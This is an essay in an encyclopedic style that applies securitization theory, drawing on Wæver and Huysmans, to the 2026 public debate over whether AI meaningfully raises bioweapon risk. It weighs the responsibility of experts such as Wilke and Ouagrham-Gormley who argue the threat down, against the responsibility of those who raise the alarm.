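# The responsibility of critics who play down AI-enabled biological threats

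## How a danger becomes a security issue, and how critics argue it down

The responsibility of critics who play down biological threats enabled by artificial intelligence (AI) is a question in the ethics of public argument and in security studies, the branch of international relations that deals with threats and responses to them. These critics argue publicly that AI is less likely to help someone make a biological weapon, or would help less, than others claim. They spare a society needless fear, expense and restriction if they are right, but people who believed them may go undefended if they are wrong. Since the 1990s, security scholars have argued over the broader question of whether anyone who speaks publicly about a threat, whether to play it up or down, shares responsibility for what the society then does.

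Two essays from the late summer of 2026 show how widely views of AI-enabled bioterrorism differ. In *Here’s how we’re all going to die*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) estimated off the cuff that it had about a 10% chance of bringing down civilization and about a 30% chance of causing world-changing destruction. Claus Wilke, a scientist who develops AI systems for protein design and has designed viruses computationally, replied within weeks. The blogger Doug Belshaw reproduced extracts from the reply, with approval, in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. In them, Wilke grants that somebody may one day do harm with an AI-designed agent, perhaps killing a couple of hundred to a couple of thousand people. But he writes that an attack that kills millions is "not something we need to worry about" for at least another few decades. His main reason is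 that more lethal viruses generally spread less easily, and nobody has done the basic science needed to get around that trade-off.

Smith and Wilke are each answerable at least for the accuracy of what they wrote and for having grounds for it. But both also tell readers what to do. Smith wants people who hope to save the world to work on this danger ahead of climate change, so if the danger is remote, he has directed effort to the wrong place. Wilke recommends disease surveillance, vaccination, antiviral research and cleaner indoor air, all of which would also help against an engineered virus. A government that followed his advice would have some defences, though perhaps none aimed at AI in particular.

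In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Jason Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, holds both camps responsible for the effects of what they say. He thinks that predictions of doom provide a justification for destabilizing remedies such as bombing data centers, and that dismissive biologists, Wilke among them, foster "a complacency that leaves us vulnerable". He objects to what these claims lead other people to do, but accuses nobody of lying. Supporting that objection requires explaining how claims about danger come to have such effects.

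### From a claim of danger to emergency measures

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the best-known account of how a danger becomes a security issue in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They call the process securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures beyond normal political rules. Rita Taureck's *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (2006) explains how it works.

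Wæver holds that an issue becomes a security issue when people label it one. He treats the label as a speech act, which is an utterance that performs an action, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. His claim is about the issue's political standing. Calling a virus a threat to national security does not change how lethal it is, but may change which officials deal with it, how fast, and under what rules.

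In the speech act, the speaker, or securitizing actor, names something that must survive (a state, a population, civilization) and claims that a danger threatens its existence. Buzan and his co-authors put the claim in the form "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant". Smith comes close to that form when he calls climate change a big deal but warns that human civilization might not be there in a few decades to suffer from it.

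So far this is only a securitizing move, in the theory's terms. It becomes securitization when an audience accepts that the actor may break rules that would otherwise apply. Anyone can make the move in principle, but Taureck stresses that success depends largely on power and position. A newsletter writer, the head of an AI company and a defence minister could therefore publish the same sentence and get very different results.

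If the audience accepts the claim, the issue passes from normal politics into emergency politics, where the actor can deal with it swiftly and without the usual democratic procedure. Some alarming statements do not ask for this exemption from normal procedure. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns of "a serious risk of a major attack" with casualties potentially in the millions. He writes that society has no choice but to take serious measures, and he lists safeguards that AI companies build into their models, laws requiring those companies to be transparent, more targeted legislation as the risks become clearer, and better defences against disease. Companies and legislatures can do all of this through ordinary procedures. On the 1998 definition, Amodei claims a very grave threat but asks for little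 or no exemption from the rules, whereas bombing data centers would require one.

None of these steps tests whether the danger is real, so a government could securitize a real epidemic and an imaginary one in the same way. Taureck regards this as a proper limit on the theory. She describes it as a tool for tracing what talk of security does, and treats what security ought to do as a separate question. A critic can therefore use the theory to show that Smith is making a securitizing move, but not that he is wrong to make it.

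Wæver regards security as a negative, "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics", and generally favours desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. He does so partly on democratic grounds, because people in the ordinary public sphere settle matters under the rules of the political system, which emergency treatment suspends. He also wants analysts to help prevent spirals in which each side's defensive measures alarm the other. But because political situations differ, he allows that an analyst trying to keep insecurity and violence low may occasionally also have to use "the dubious instrument of securitisation".

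Desecuritizing speech is public argument that something should not be treated as a security threat, or is a smaller one than claimed. This definition covers two different arguments. Wilke disputes the size of the threat, since he thinks the catastrophe is very improbable. Another critic might think the danger is considerable and still want health ministries and legislatures to handle it through their usual procedures. Evidence that would refute Wilke might not refute this second critic.

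Some critics play down one threat to draw attention to others. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, April Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses the chemical agent chloropicrin in Ukraine and the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare. Both have long careers in arms control or weapons defence, and they want the security establishment to pay more attention to such weapons and to rank AI below them. Their paper is desecuritizing speech about AI and close to securitizing speech about existing arsenals. If Jef Huysmans is right that even a scholar's writing about security can help to produce what it describes, critics are part of that process too.

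### Threat inflation and the two errors

The usual charge against those who warn is threat inflation, which means exaggerating a danger beyond what the evidence supports. Arnold and Mauroni make this charge when they write that American policy increasingly relies on "exaggerated predictions of superweapons". They concede that the concerns about AI "may be valid", but they object to letting a hypothetical threat displace known ones before anyone has produced a threat assessment that goes further than a proof of concept.

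The standard example is the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), that fear so preoccupied the Bush administration that the United States went to war in Iraq, while terrorists of the period only experimented with crude, low-lethality weapons. In the terms of the 1998 book, the audience accepted the claim and extraordinary measures followed. The same article also considers a possible dystopian future, so its author evidently does not take past hype as proof that later warnings are hype too.

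Threat inflation means claiming more danger than the evidence supports, whether or not the feared event then happens. A speaker with no good grounds can be right by luck, and one who reports the evidence faithfully can still be wrong. Evidence is also unusually thin in this field. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, compared with a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what has stopped people from using biological weapons. The record therefore gives little support for great confidence in either warnings or reassurances.

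Sorting statements by how things turn out gives four cases.

| | The threat is serious | The threat is not serious |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker warns** | Sound warning | False alarm |
| **The speaker reassures** | False reassurance | Sound reassurance |

A false alarm treats a minor threat as serious, and false reassurance treats a serious threat as minor. The speaker has to choose between warning and reassuring before anyone knows whether the threat is serious. The table does not show how much harm each error does.

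Real statements don't fit neatly into the cells. Smith's 10% leaves a 90% chance that civilization survives AI-enabled bioterrorism, so its survival would not show that he had raised a false alarm. Wilke's statement is easier to refute, since an attack with an AI-designed virus that killed millions within the next decade or two would be enough. An attack that killed a thousand people would be consistent with what he wrote, but many of his readers would probably still feel misled. "Serious" needs a threshold, and the two men have set very different ones. Wilke also doubts that a designed virus could do more damage than COVID, which he says killed many millions, but damage on that scale would itself be a catastrophe by most standards outside this debate.

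### What people fear from AI in biology

Much of the fear concerns who could carry out an attack. Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, which few people have together. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a great deal to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who would like to do it lacks the skill and discipline. He worries that an AI model could guide such a person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support guides a computer user. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The chief threat they saw was a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Others fear that AI could help create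 worse pathogens. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said in GBH's *Human viruses created by AI* (2026) that for nearly any virus that vaccines now hold in check, some variant could overcome immunity and spread. He regards AI design of viruses as a step towards making such variants. The research is hard to restrict because it is also medical research. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) said that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

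These fears involve two kinds of AI tool. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text. They answer questions in plain language, pull together scattered information, write laboratory procedures and help work out why a procedure failed. Biological design tools are narrower and more technical. They predict the structure of a protein, propose new proteins or estimate what a mutation will do. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Design tools are harder to use than chatbots, which almost anyone can use. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, searched AlphaFold's database for a protein she half remembered and could make little of the results.

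Kaelber thinks the design tools matter most. He writes that perhaps one in a thousand designs for proteins that bind to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025, so a small team can now make meaningful progress. But he says the tools cannot invent a wholly new virus, and nobody can manufacture one without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain. If he is right that the capability lies mainly in design tools, stronger safeguards on chatbots will do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. Most design tools are open-source and have no safeguards. However, the boundary between chatbots and design tools is shifting. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to put their biological questions to AI agents, which will run the specialized tools for them and explain the output in ordinary language.

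The users differ as much as the tools. A novice has no laboratory training and would rely on a chatbot for nearly everything. A trained actor, such as a disgruntled postdoctoral virologist or the staff of a state programme, already has the basic skills and could put a design tool to use. Amodei worries a good deal about people near the novice end, while most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors. Kaelber worries about a group in between, "moderately skilled people" who could alter existing viruses. A critic may therefore have good grounds to reassure readers about novices with chatbots but none to reassure them about virologists with design tools, and readers who see only the word "AI" will miss the difference.

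Specialists use the word uplift for how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with other available help. If a chatbot gives a correct answer that any search engine would also have given, it provides no uplift, even if the answer looks sinister. To measure uplift, researchers can give one group an AI model and another only the ordinary internet, then compare how many people in each complete a task. Even a large relative gain matters little if the baseline is low enough. Tripling a one-in-a-million chance of success adds far less danger than tripling a one-in-ten chance.

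Many of the reasons for expecting low uplift rest on tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera includes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory procedures require. Transformer gives the example of a theater student, who could not learn from any number of textbooks how to measure out exactly 50 microliters of liquid without contaminating it. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* extends the argument from the individual worker to the whole project. It argues that analysts overrate knowledge that people can write down and underrate both tacit skill and the work of joining the stages of weapons development into a lasting system.

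Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create "a false sense of security". They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a working bomb. The dispute is partly about what counts as tacit knowledge. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, suggested to Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. A language model can hold those facts and could pass them on to a beginner in writing, but the beginner would still have to practise manual skills such as using a pipette steadily.

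## Huysmans's argument that writing about security is a political act

In the preface to *The Politics of Insecurity* (2006), Jef Huysmans, a political scientist who works on security and migration, recalls a conversation with a colleague who wanted, in the early 1990s, to find out whether migration was a real threat or an imagined one. The project made Huysmans uneasy whatever the answer, even though the colleague might well have concluded that people feared migrants for no good reason. He thought that studying migrants as a possible danger already sets up a particular relation between them and everyone else. People who regard refugees as a humanitarian question can feel compassion for them or see them as holders of rights, while those who regard them as a security question are more likely to fear them and want to keep them out.

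Western European governments once treated migration mainly as a matter of employment and economic policy. According to Huysmans's *The European Union and the Securitization of Migration* (2000), political debate from the 1980s increasingly presented migration as a strain on domestic integration and a danger to public order. Police forces in different countries were also starting to cooperate against drugs, terrorism and cross-border crime, and they included immigration and asylum in the same discussions. The French political scientist Didier Bigo calls the result a security continuum. Officials link quite different matters in one account of danger, and people seeking asylum then acquire some of the stigma of terrorism.

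Huysmans describes the dilemma of writing security, in which scholars who write about security may help to produce the securitization they criticize. He had a version of this argument by 1993, in a paper from Leuven, *Migrants as a Security Problem*, which became a book chapter in 1995. He stated it more fully in French in *Dire et écrire la sécurité* ("saying and writing security", 1998) and restated it in English in a 1999 paper and a 2002 article.

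### The premises

The argument of the 1998 article can be set out in five premises and a conclusion.

1. Talk of security does something as well as describing something.
2. Speakers do not fully control what their talk of security does.
3. Anyone who investigates whether an issue is a security problem has to use the language of security, even if the answer turns out to be no.
4. Such an investigation therefore risks helping to make the issue a security problem.
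5. Some scholars think that securitizing the issue would be harmful and want to prevent it, but they would be doing poor research if they ignored the fact that others treat it as a security matter.

Conclusion: these scholars risk bringing about what they want to prevent if they write, and they fail at their job if they don't.

To explain the first premise, Huysmans contrasts two sentences. "An apple falls from a tree" reports an observation. "Drugs are a major security problem in our cities" looks like a report too, but it changes what drugs mean in public life, and it may bring in the police and specialist knowledge about threats. When people use the language of security for migration, terrorism, drugs and the single European market, these also begin to look like parts of one problem.

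Huysmans's second premise is that a security problem arises from the way many people's actions affect one another within existing institutions. This separates him from writers who treat securitization as a mistake, such as officials' misperception of migrants, that a scholar can correct by pointing it out. A writer's good intentions do not determine how a newspaper, a ministry or a rival party will interpret the text. He says the risk is also higher in security studies than in most fields because its scholars usually write in heated political settings and often mean to influence policy.

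The fifth premise limits who faces the dilemma. Somebody who wants a government to treat migration as an emergency can write about it as a threat with a clear conscience. So can somebody who uses the language of security to draw attention to human rights abuses. Huysmans allows for this second use, though he doubts that such writers can control the effects of that language. The first four premises still apply to both writers, since their words have effects too, but they don't mind the effects they expect.

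In the 1999 paper, which Taureck quotes, Huysmans calls any security utterance "potentially securitizing". He concludes only that there is a risk of this, not that every such utterance securitizes. He argues from a theory of language and from examples, and does not measure how often, or how much, critical writing about a threat increases fear of it. Even if the fourth premise is true, the effect could be tiny in most cases.

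### How denying a threat can keep it alive

The most useful part of Huysmans's argument for judging critics is an example about drugs. Suppose a researcher looks for a correlation between Turkish immigration and the heroin market and finds none. The finding favours the immigrants, but the researcher still designed the study on the assumption that one group of foreigners might have a special relation to one kind of crime. Huysmans says that the study makes the question legitimate even if it refutes the correlation. A reader may conclude that there is probably no link, but that it is reasonable to look for one.

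Doug Belshaw's headline for his extracts from Claus Wilke has a similar effect. It says that AI-engineered superviruses probably won't kill us all any time soon. The headline is meant to reassure, but it also presents AI and deadly viruses together to readers who had never connected them. "Probably" and "any time soon" are honest qualifications, but they leave room for worry.

One obvious way out is to argue that the public picture of the threat is distorted and to correct it. Huysmans sees some critical value in this approach but calls it problematic, even schizophrenic. His example is Monica den Boer, who studies European policing. Writing about border controls, she criticized an ideology that led the public to believe that international crime and illegal immigration were new phenomena, made worse by the removal of internal borders. Huysmans objects that critics who take this approach first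 analyse how talk creates the threat, then condemn the talk for failing to match a reality that supposedly exists apart from it. He thinks nobody can get at such a reality, because a thing like "immigrant crime" only becomes visible through the ways people discuss and record it.

This is the least persuasive step in the article. Police forces choose which crimes to count and how to sort offenders, and a researcher who ignores those choices will be misled. But this does not mean that all accounts of crime are equally good, or that a correct account cannot weaken a false one. The five premises require only the weaker claim that a correction can have side effects.

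Another response is to show that a threat which now seems natural has a history and might never have arisen. Lene Hansen did this for Slovenia in the 1980s, tracing how nationalists made enemies of people who had not been natural enemies. Huysmans objects that a threat can be a product of chance and still have real effects, and that scholars who trace how people talk about a threat repeat much of that talk. Offering a different account may not help much either, because it has to compete with the dominant one and often shares its assumptions. He cites Bigo's observation that defenders of migrants' human rights and defenders of tighter security often agree about what is insecure and disagree only about the remedy.

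Opponents of security measures have much the same difficulty in other fields. Kirsch (2016) points out in *On the difficulties of speaking out against security* that nobody can easily campaign for insecurity. So opponents present freedom, privacy or human rights as threatened and in need of protection. Similarly, a critic who says that biosecurity rules endanger medical research may be right, but is answering one claim of danger with another.

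### Who can make a threat stick

Huysmans prefers to study why some people's statements about security count for more than others'. He draws on Wæver and Bigo. Wæver gives the main role to statesmen, who speak in the name of the state and can claim special powers on its behalf. Bigo gives it to security professionals such as police officers, whose jobs allow them to produce technical knowledge that others find credible. He thinks their knowledge shapes what politicians later say in a society that relies heavily on professional expertise. These professionals may include academics.

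This makes the dilemma more serious for some kinds of writing than for others. Bigo writes as a sociologist about how the police come to define threats and does not define threats himself, so his work has less power to securitize migration than a technical study that sets out to identify dangerous groups. Huysmans suspects that Bigo intends this, but does not think it solves the problem, because once a text enters a political fight, other people can reinterpret it and use it for their own ends.

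On this account, a technical assessment of what a modified pathogen could do would have more influence than an essay on how officials talk about bioterrorism, because it contains the sort of knowledge a ministry can use. This would be true even if the assessment's author meant it to be reassuring.

But authority does not guarantee that a claim of danger will succeed. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, securitization theory has hardly begun, after thirty years, to explain why some claims succeed and others fail. The American military has repeatedly declared that climate change matters for national security, yet many climate change deniers are foreign policy hawks who supposedly defer to the military. Franklin Roosevelt, a gifted speaker and a sitting president, struggled to convince a sceptical public that Germany was an imminent threat. George W. Bush, a weaker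 orator, had far more success in presenting the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the start of a global war. This gap in the theory is a problem for Huysmans as well as for Wæver, because without an explanation nobody can say how much risk a particular critic runs by writing.

### Whether scholars answer for the effects of their work

In his 1999 article *Observers or Advocates?*, Johan Eriksson applied this problem to the founders of the theory. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had extended the study of security from military matters to the economy, the environment and the identity of societies. Eriksson charged that this helped to spread the security label when they claimed only to observe its use, which in his terms made them advocates whether or not they wanted to be.

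Wæver answered in the same journal with *Securitizing Sectors?* (1999). Taureck cites a page of that reply as recognizing that an analyst's own writing may contribute to securitization, so Wæver does not seem to have denied this. He and his colleagues had already faced the question over "societal security", their term for the security of a society's identity as distinct from that of the state. In a passage that Huysmans quotes, they ask whether the concept might lend legitimacy to xenophobic reactions against foreigners. They answer that it might, but that they have to run the risk because they need the concept to understand what is going on. Whether this defence succeeds depends on how much harm the concept does and how much understanding it provides, and they could hardly have known either in advance.

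Taureck defends the theory differently, using her distinction between what security does and what it ought to do. She argues that Huysmans and other moral critics confuse the practice of securitization with the theory about it. Whether an analyst approves of an emergency a minister declares does not change the finding about how it came about, so she concludes that moral criticism cannot refute the theory. Analysts can argue for or against a particular emergency in what Wæver calls "securitization studies", a wider field that includes moral argument. Taureck, who now publishes as Rita Floyd, later developed a theory of when securitization is justified.

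Taureck is right that a historian can work out how a government came to treat an epidemic as an emergency without deciding whether it should have done. But the historian's work can still have political effects, because an article that covers only what security does may reach a minister who finds it useful. Taureck more or less grants this. She accepts that Huysmans's dilemma is inescapable and that the analyst is therefore political, and then asks "does this matter?" It does not affect the usefulness of the tool, which is what she set out to defend, but it may matter a good deal to people who live with the policies that follow.

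Taureck's division also does little to defend the critics in the biological debate, because it places them among the people who take political positions. Wilke, and Arnold and Mauroni, argue about how large the threat is and what should come first, rather than tracing how others present AI as a threat.

Claudia Aradau draws the moral conclusion that Taureck resists. In a 2004 article that Taureck discusses at length, she argues that analysts help to produce the political reality they describe and so have political responsibility for it. She wants them to struggle against security by appealing to emancipation, which she thinks follows an opposite logic. Her claim about responsibility is hard to reject entirely. If a scholar can foresee that a text will make life worse for a group of people, "I was only describing" is a weak excuse. But influence alone does not establish responsibility. A scholar's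 effect may have been tiny or unpredictable, or somebody else may have produced it by misquoting the work.

Another difficulty is that the appeal to emancipation, which fits migration fairly well, fits a pathogen less well. The security label can itself cause much of the harm to migrants, but with a pathogen, people also need protection from the pathogen itself. Taureck, following Wæver, similarly objects that no single ideal can guide advice in every political situation.

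Critics who want to help people whom the security debate ignores face a different problem. Bertrand (2018), in *Can the subaltern securitize?*, takes up what Hansen had called the silence problem. In securitization theory, a threat counts only when somebody has voiced it successfully, and Bertrand describes three ways in which the subaltern, meaning people on the margins of power, may fail to do that. In locutionary silencing, they do not get to speak at all. In illocutionary disablement, they speak, but their circumstances prevent their words from counting as the warning they intend. In illocutionary frustration, the audience understands the warning but refuses to accept it.

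Scholars who notice the silence often try to remedy it by describing the danger these people face. Bertrand argues that these scholars then do what they had denounced, because they speak for the people they want to help and present them as a security matter, usually on terms those people did not choose. Someone who complained that the debate about bioterrorism overlooks countries with weak health services would face the same problem. It would be hard to make the complaint without portraying the inhabitants as endangered, and few of them would have had any say in how they were portrayed.

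Bertrand's argument is a good reason to ask people what they fear before writing about it, but a weaker reason to keep quiet. If nobody with a public voice mentions a danger to people without one, those people may avoid being misrepresented but still be harmed.

Scholars may strengthen officials' account of a threat by advising them, but they give up a chance to change it by keeping away. Trine Villumsen and Christian Büger (2010) describe three roles for scholars in this position. Antonio Gramsci's organic intellectual belongs to a social group and puts its outlook and interests into words. Pierre Bourdieu's collective intellectual joins other researchers to intervene in public with the authority of independent scholarship. Richard Rorty's ironist doubts that his or her own way of describing the world is final and offers others.

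In the biological debate, an organic intellectual might be a microbiologist who speaks for public health workers and their worries about funding. A panel of virologists, AI researchers and security scholars who publish a joint assessment would come close to the collective intellectual. An ironist might describe engineered pandemics as a problem of bad ventilation, to see what changes when the description leaves out soldiers and terrorists. If Huysmans is right about authority, the panel would have the most influence, so it would also do the most damage if it were wrong. The ironist would probably do the least damage, but might also do little to change policy. Choosing one of these roles does not help a scholar determine whether the danger is real.

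Some researchers deal with the problem by making their own influence part of what they study. Weiss Evans, Leese and Rychnovská (2020) use three cases from their own research on science, technology and security to examine how they have tried to study the field "and therein shape" it. This at least makes their influence visible to readers. A critic of AI warnings could do something similar by saying who the argument is for, what the critic wants those readers to do, and what they should still worry about.

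### From feeding alarm to calming people about a real threat

Huysmans worried that critics might strengthen a fear against their wishes. He did not discuss critics who calm people about a danger that turns out to be serious; that possibility is an inference from his premises. Aradau comes near it in a 2001 text quoted by Taureck, where she wrote that both securitizing and desecuritizing techniques "can have disquieting consequences". She does not name false reassurance as one of them in the quoted passage.

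According to the first two premises, public talk about danger changes how people treat an issue, in ways the speaker does not fully control. Neither premise is limited to talk that raises alarm. If a persuasive claim of danger can help get an issue treated as an emergency, a persuasive denial may help prevent that. If it does, and the danger is real and emergency treatment would have helped, people are worse off because of what the critic said.

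Those who recommend desecuritization, as Wæver does, have particular reason to accept Huysmans's argument, since there would be little point in making their case publicly if doing so never changed anything. A critic who claims that desecuritizing speech can relieve needless fears must accept that it can also relieve justified ones, and so cannot dismiss it as mere commentary.

The inference assumes that a danger exists whatever people say about it, which Huysmans would be reluctant to grant. He objected to critics who compare talk about migration with a reality outside the talk. Calling reassurance false requires that same comparison, because reassurance can only be false if it gets a fact wrong. With a virus, the comparison seems hard to avoid. What people say can affect whether they wear masks, get vaccinated or fund a laboratory, and so how far the virus spreads, but the virus does not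 become harmless because a society agrees to call it harmless. Anyone who extends Huysmans's argument to biological threats should therefore keep his premises about the effects of speech and drop his objection to checking speech against the facts. Critics who accuse others of threat inflation have to do the same, since that charge also compares what people say with the evidence.

The two halves of the argument also seem to conflict, since it is not obvious how denying a threat could both keep it alive and make people too calm. Both are possible because associating AI with a threat is different from being alarmed by it. A reader of Belshaw's post might connect AI with engineered viruses for the first time and also decide that there is no need to worry for a few decades. The eff
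ects may also differ between readers. An official whose job is to look for new threats might take the whole argument as a sign that the subject needs funding, while a member of the public stops thinking about it. Huysmans's premises allow for both effects, but showing which is larger would take evidence about actual readers.

Research on silence gives some indirect support for the second half. In a study that Bertrand quotes, Nicole Jackson found that terrorism and drug trafficking had received most of the attention in Muslim Central Asia, while the trafficking of women for prostitution had not reached the top of national or international security agendas. Jackson observed that the women there had almost no voice. The case shows that a serious harm can get too little attention when no one manages to establish it as a threat, even if no one claims it is harmless. A successful denial could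 have the same effect.

Reassuring an audience may also take less authority than alarming it. Someone who asks for emergency powers has to persuade the audience to accept unusual measures, while someone who argues against a measure that does not yet exist succeeds if the audience carries on as before. This changes once an emergency programme has staff and money, because its professionals then have their own reasons to keep it going. A critic may therefore have more influence early in a debate, when the measures are still proposals and there is likely to be the least evidence about the danger.

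If specialist knowledge makes a claim of danger more credible, it probably does the same for a claim of safety. A reader who cannot judge the biology has some reason to trust Wilke over a political theorist. Huysmans addressed his dilemma to security scholars, who often have modest influence over what the public fears. If his argument is extended to people who play down threats, more of the responsibility falls on scientists with a public audience, many of whom will never have heard of securitization theory.

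How much responsibility critics bear remains open. Reassurance has effects, but whether a critic deserves blame when events turn out badly also depends on what the critic knew and how carefully he or she spoke. The premises apply equally to warnings, so they favour neither side. They also imply that critics cannot easily avoid responsibility by staying silent. A virologist who privately thinks a publicized threat is exaggerated, but says nothing for fear of being wrong, leaves the public to hear mainly from people who are more alarmed.

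## The case for arguing biological threats down

Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. She concluded that the people who understand biological threats best mostly work in laboratories, government agencies or national security, and don't write about the risks publicly. Advocacy and policy organizations write about them instead, and their incentives push them towards worst cases. Olvera thinks this is a big reason why public discussion treats AI-enabled weapons as closer and easier to obtain than practitioners do. A few specialists have nevertheless argued in public that the danger is smaller or more remote than headlines make it seem.

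### Why written instructions are not enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, makes the most detailed argument of this kind in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026). The "de-skilling" narrative is the idea that each new technology reduces the need for expertise and so makes biological weapons accessible to untrained people. She says analysts have made this claim since the 1980s, about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, CRISPR gene editing and now AI. But past weapons programmes usually had the technology they needed. They struggled to build and keep skills, to fit the parts of the work together, and to adapt other people's methods to their own sites.

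Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon that scientists at an institute in Russia designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received extensive protocols and samples, but production still took five years. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant then took three more years of experiments and tests, and the final weapon differed from the original. Another plant, which was supposed to produce a smallpox weapon, also needed the designers on site.

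Ouagrham-Gormley explains such delays by noting that tacit knowledge takes several forms. Individuals have some of it, and a scientist may do something essential to an experiment without noticing. A colleague may pick up the habit, also without noticing, over a long period of working together. Teams have knowledge that no single member fully has, and most of it is lost when the team breaks up. An organization's culture and the way it arranges work also affect whether people learn from one another. No one person can have all of this, so a lone attacker with perfect instructions would still lack much of what the Stepnogorsk staff lacked.

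Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some of their tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side, but she thinks analysts mistake this one form for all of it. Her argument is a reply to people who think much supposedly tacit knowledge consists of many scattered facts that a language model could pass on.

She has two further objections to the claim that AI can close the gap. The first is that untrained users cannot tell when a model is wrong, and experiments have found critical errors in protocols written by AI. This objection will weaken as models improve. The second is that even correct written instructions don't give the reader laboratory skills or the judgement to adapt a method to local conditions. This objection doesn't depend on how good the model is, though trials that give novices AI help can test how much it matters in practice.

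Ouagrham-Gormley also complains that most assessments of AI stop at the first stage, designing a biological agent. Turning an agent into a weapon takes several more stages, which require different skills, and a failure at one can ruin the work done before it. Even the American and Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they could not overcome. Covert programmes usually start with little expertise, and their need for secrecy makes it harder for their members to learn.

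The scenario at the start of Smith's essay leaves out nearly all of this. In 2029, a 16-year-old whose crush has rejected him tells a language model without safeguards to design some viruses and have a laboratory post them to him. Smith could reply that the boy doesn't need the skills himself if he can hire people who have them. In that case, much would depend on whether laboratories check what their customers order, and Stepnogorsk provides no evidence about that.

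The Soviet case has other limits as evidence. The plant did eventually produce the weapon, so the missing knowledge only delayed production. It was also a state factory whose staff had no AI to consult. The case is strong evidence that good instructions are not enough by themselves, but we can learn much less from it about what a small group of trained people could do with a current model and several years to spare.

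### Poor weapons and distant possibilities

The practitioners Olvera interviewed also doubt that many people would want a biological weapon. An attacker cannot control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and can hardly vaccinate his own side without revealing the plan. Someone with a practical goal will nearly always do better with a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. AI makes several of these easier too, so it doesn't yet much change which weapon an attacker would choose. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001.

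This argument works well for attackers who weigh costs and benefits, but badly for Smith's teenager, who wants to kill everyone and so has no side to protect. Olvera warns against treating the matter as settled, because automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs and economic upheaval could leave more people with a grievance.

Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, is more guarded. In an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, she grants that AI can be a concern for biological weapons development but writes that "that possibility remains distant". She doesn't say how distant or give a probability, and she expects it will take some time to work out what combining AI and biotechnology makes possible. Her position is honest at this early stage, but it gives a government little to plan with.

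Most of Vogel's article is about using AI to detect weapons programmes. In September 2025 President Trump called for an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Vogel thinks AI could usefully search scientific papers, purchasing records and satellite images for signs of illicit work. But it cannot assess tacit knowledge and is poor at inferring intentions, and false or missing data could lead it to mischaracterize a threat. She notes that AI can also spread disinformation, such as Russia's unsupported accusations that the United States and its allies are working on biological weapons. A verification system that treated such material as reliable could raise a false alarm about an innocent government.

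### An argument from the biology of viruses

Claus Wilke's argument would hold even if an attacker had all the skills Ouagrham-Gormley describes. In the extracts Belshaw reproduces, Wilke illustrates the trade-off between lethality and spread with two kinds of influenza. The common seasonal strain H3N2 passes easily from person to person. The bird flu H5N1 causes more severe disease but infects people deeper in the lungs, which limits its spread. Wilke writes that people who think AI could get around this trade-off without long and expensive experiments have left science for something closer to religion.

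Wilke also points out that a disgruntled teenager could blow up a busy shopping mall with a fertilizer bomb and no AI, so he regards an attack of roughly that size as terrible for the victims but no threat to humanity's existence. He doesn't think a more lethal virus would necessarily kill more people. COVID killed millions partly because many infections were mild enough for people to dismiss. He even calls designing a virus with AI "virtually impossible", though he presumably means a dangerous new virus, since he has designed viruses himself.

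Wilke's experience makes him a credible source on what current tools can do. It gives him less authority on the next few decades, because his forecast depends on how fast AI and basic virology advance. He says the trade-off has held "to date". Most of the evidence for it comes from viruses that evolved naturally, but the dispute is about whether a designer could do what evolution has not.

Other experts see a much smaller gap between medicine and harm. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID, says in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that it takes only "a very small tweak" to get from a gene therapy to a much more harmful virus. Jha and Wilke may not contradict each other, because Jha is talking about making a virus more harmful than it was, and Wilke about making one that could kill on a vast scale.

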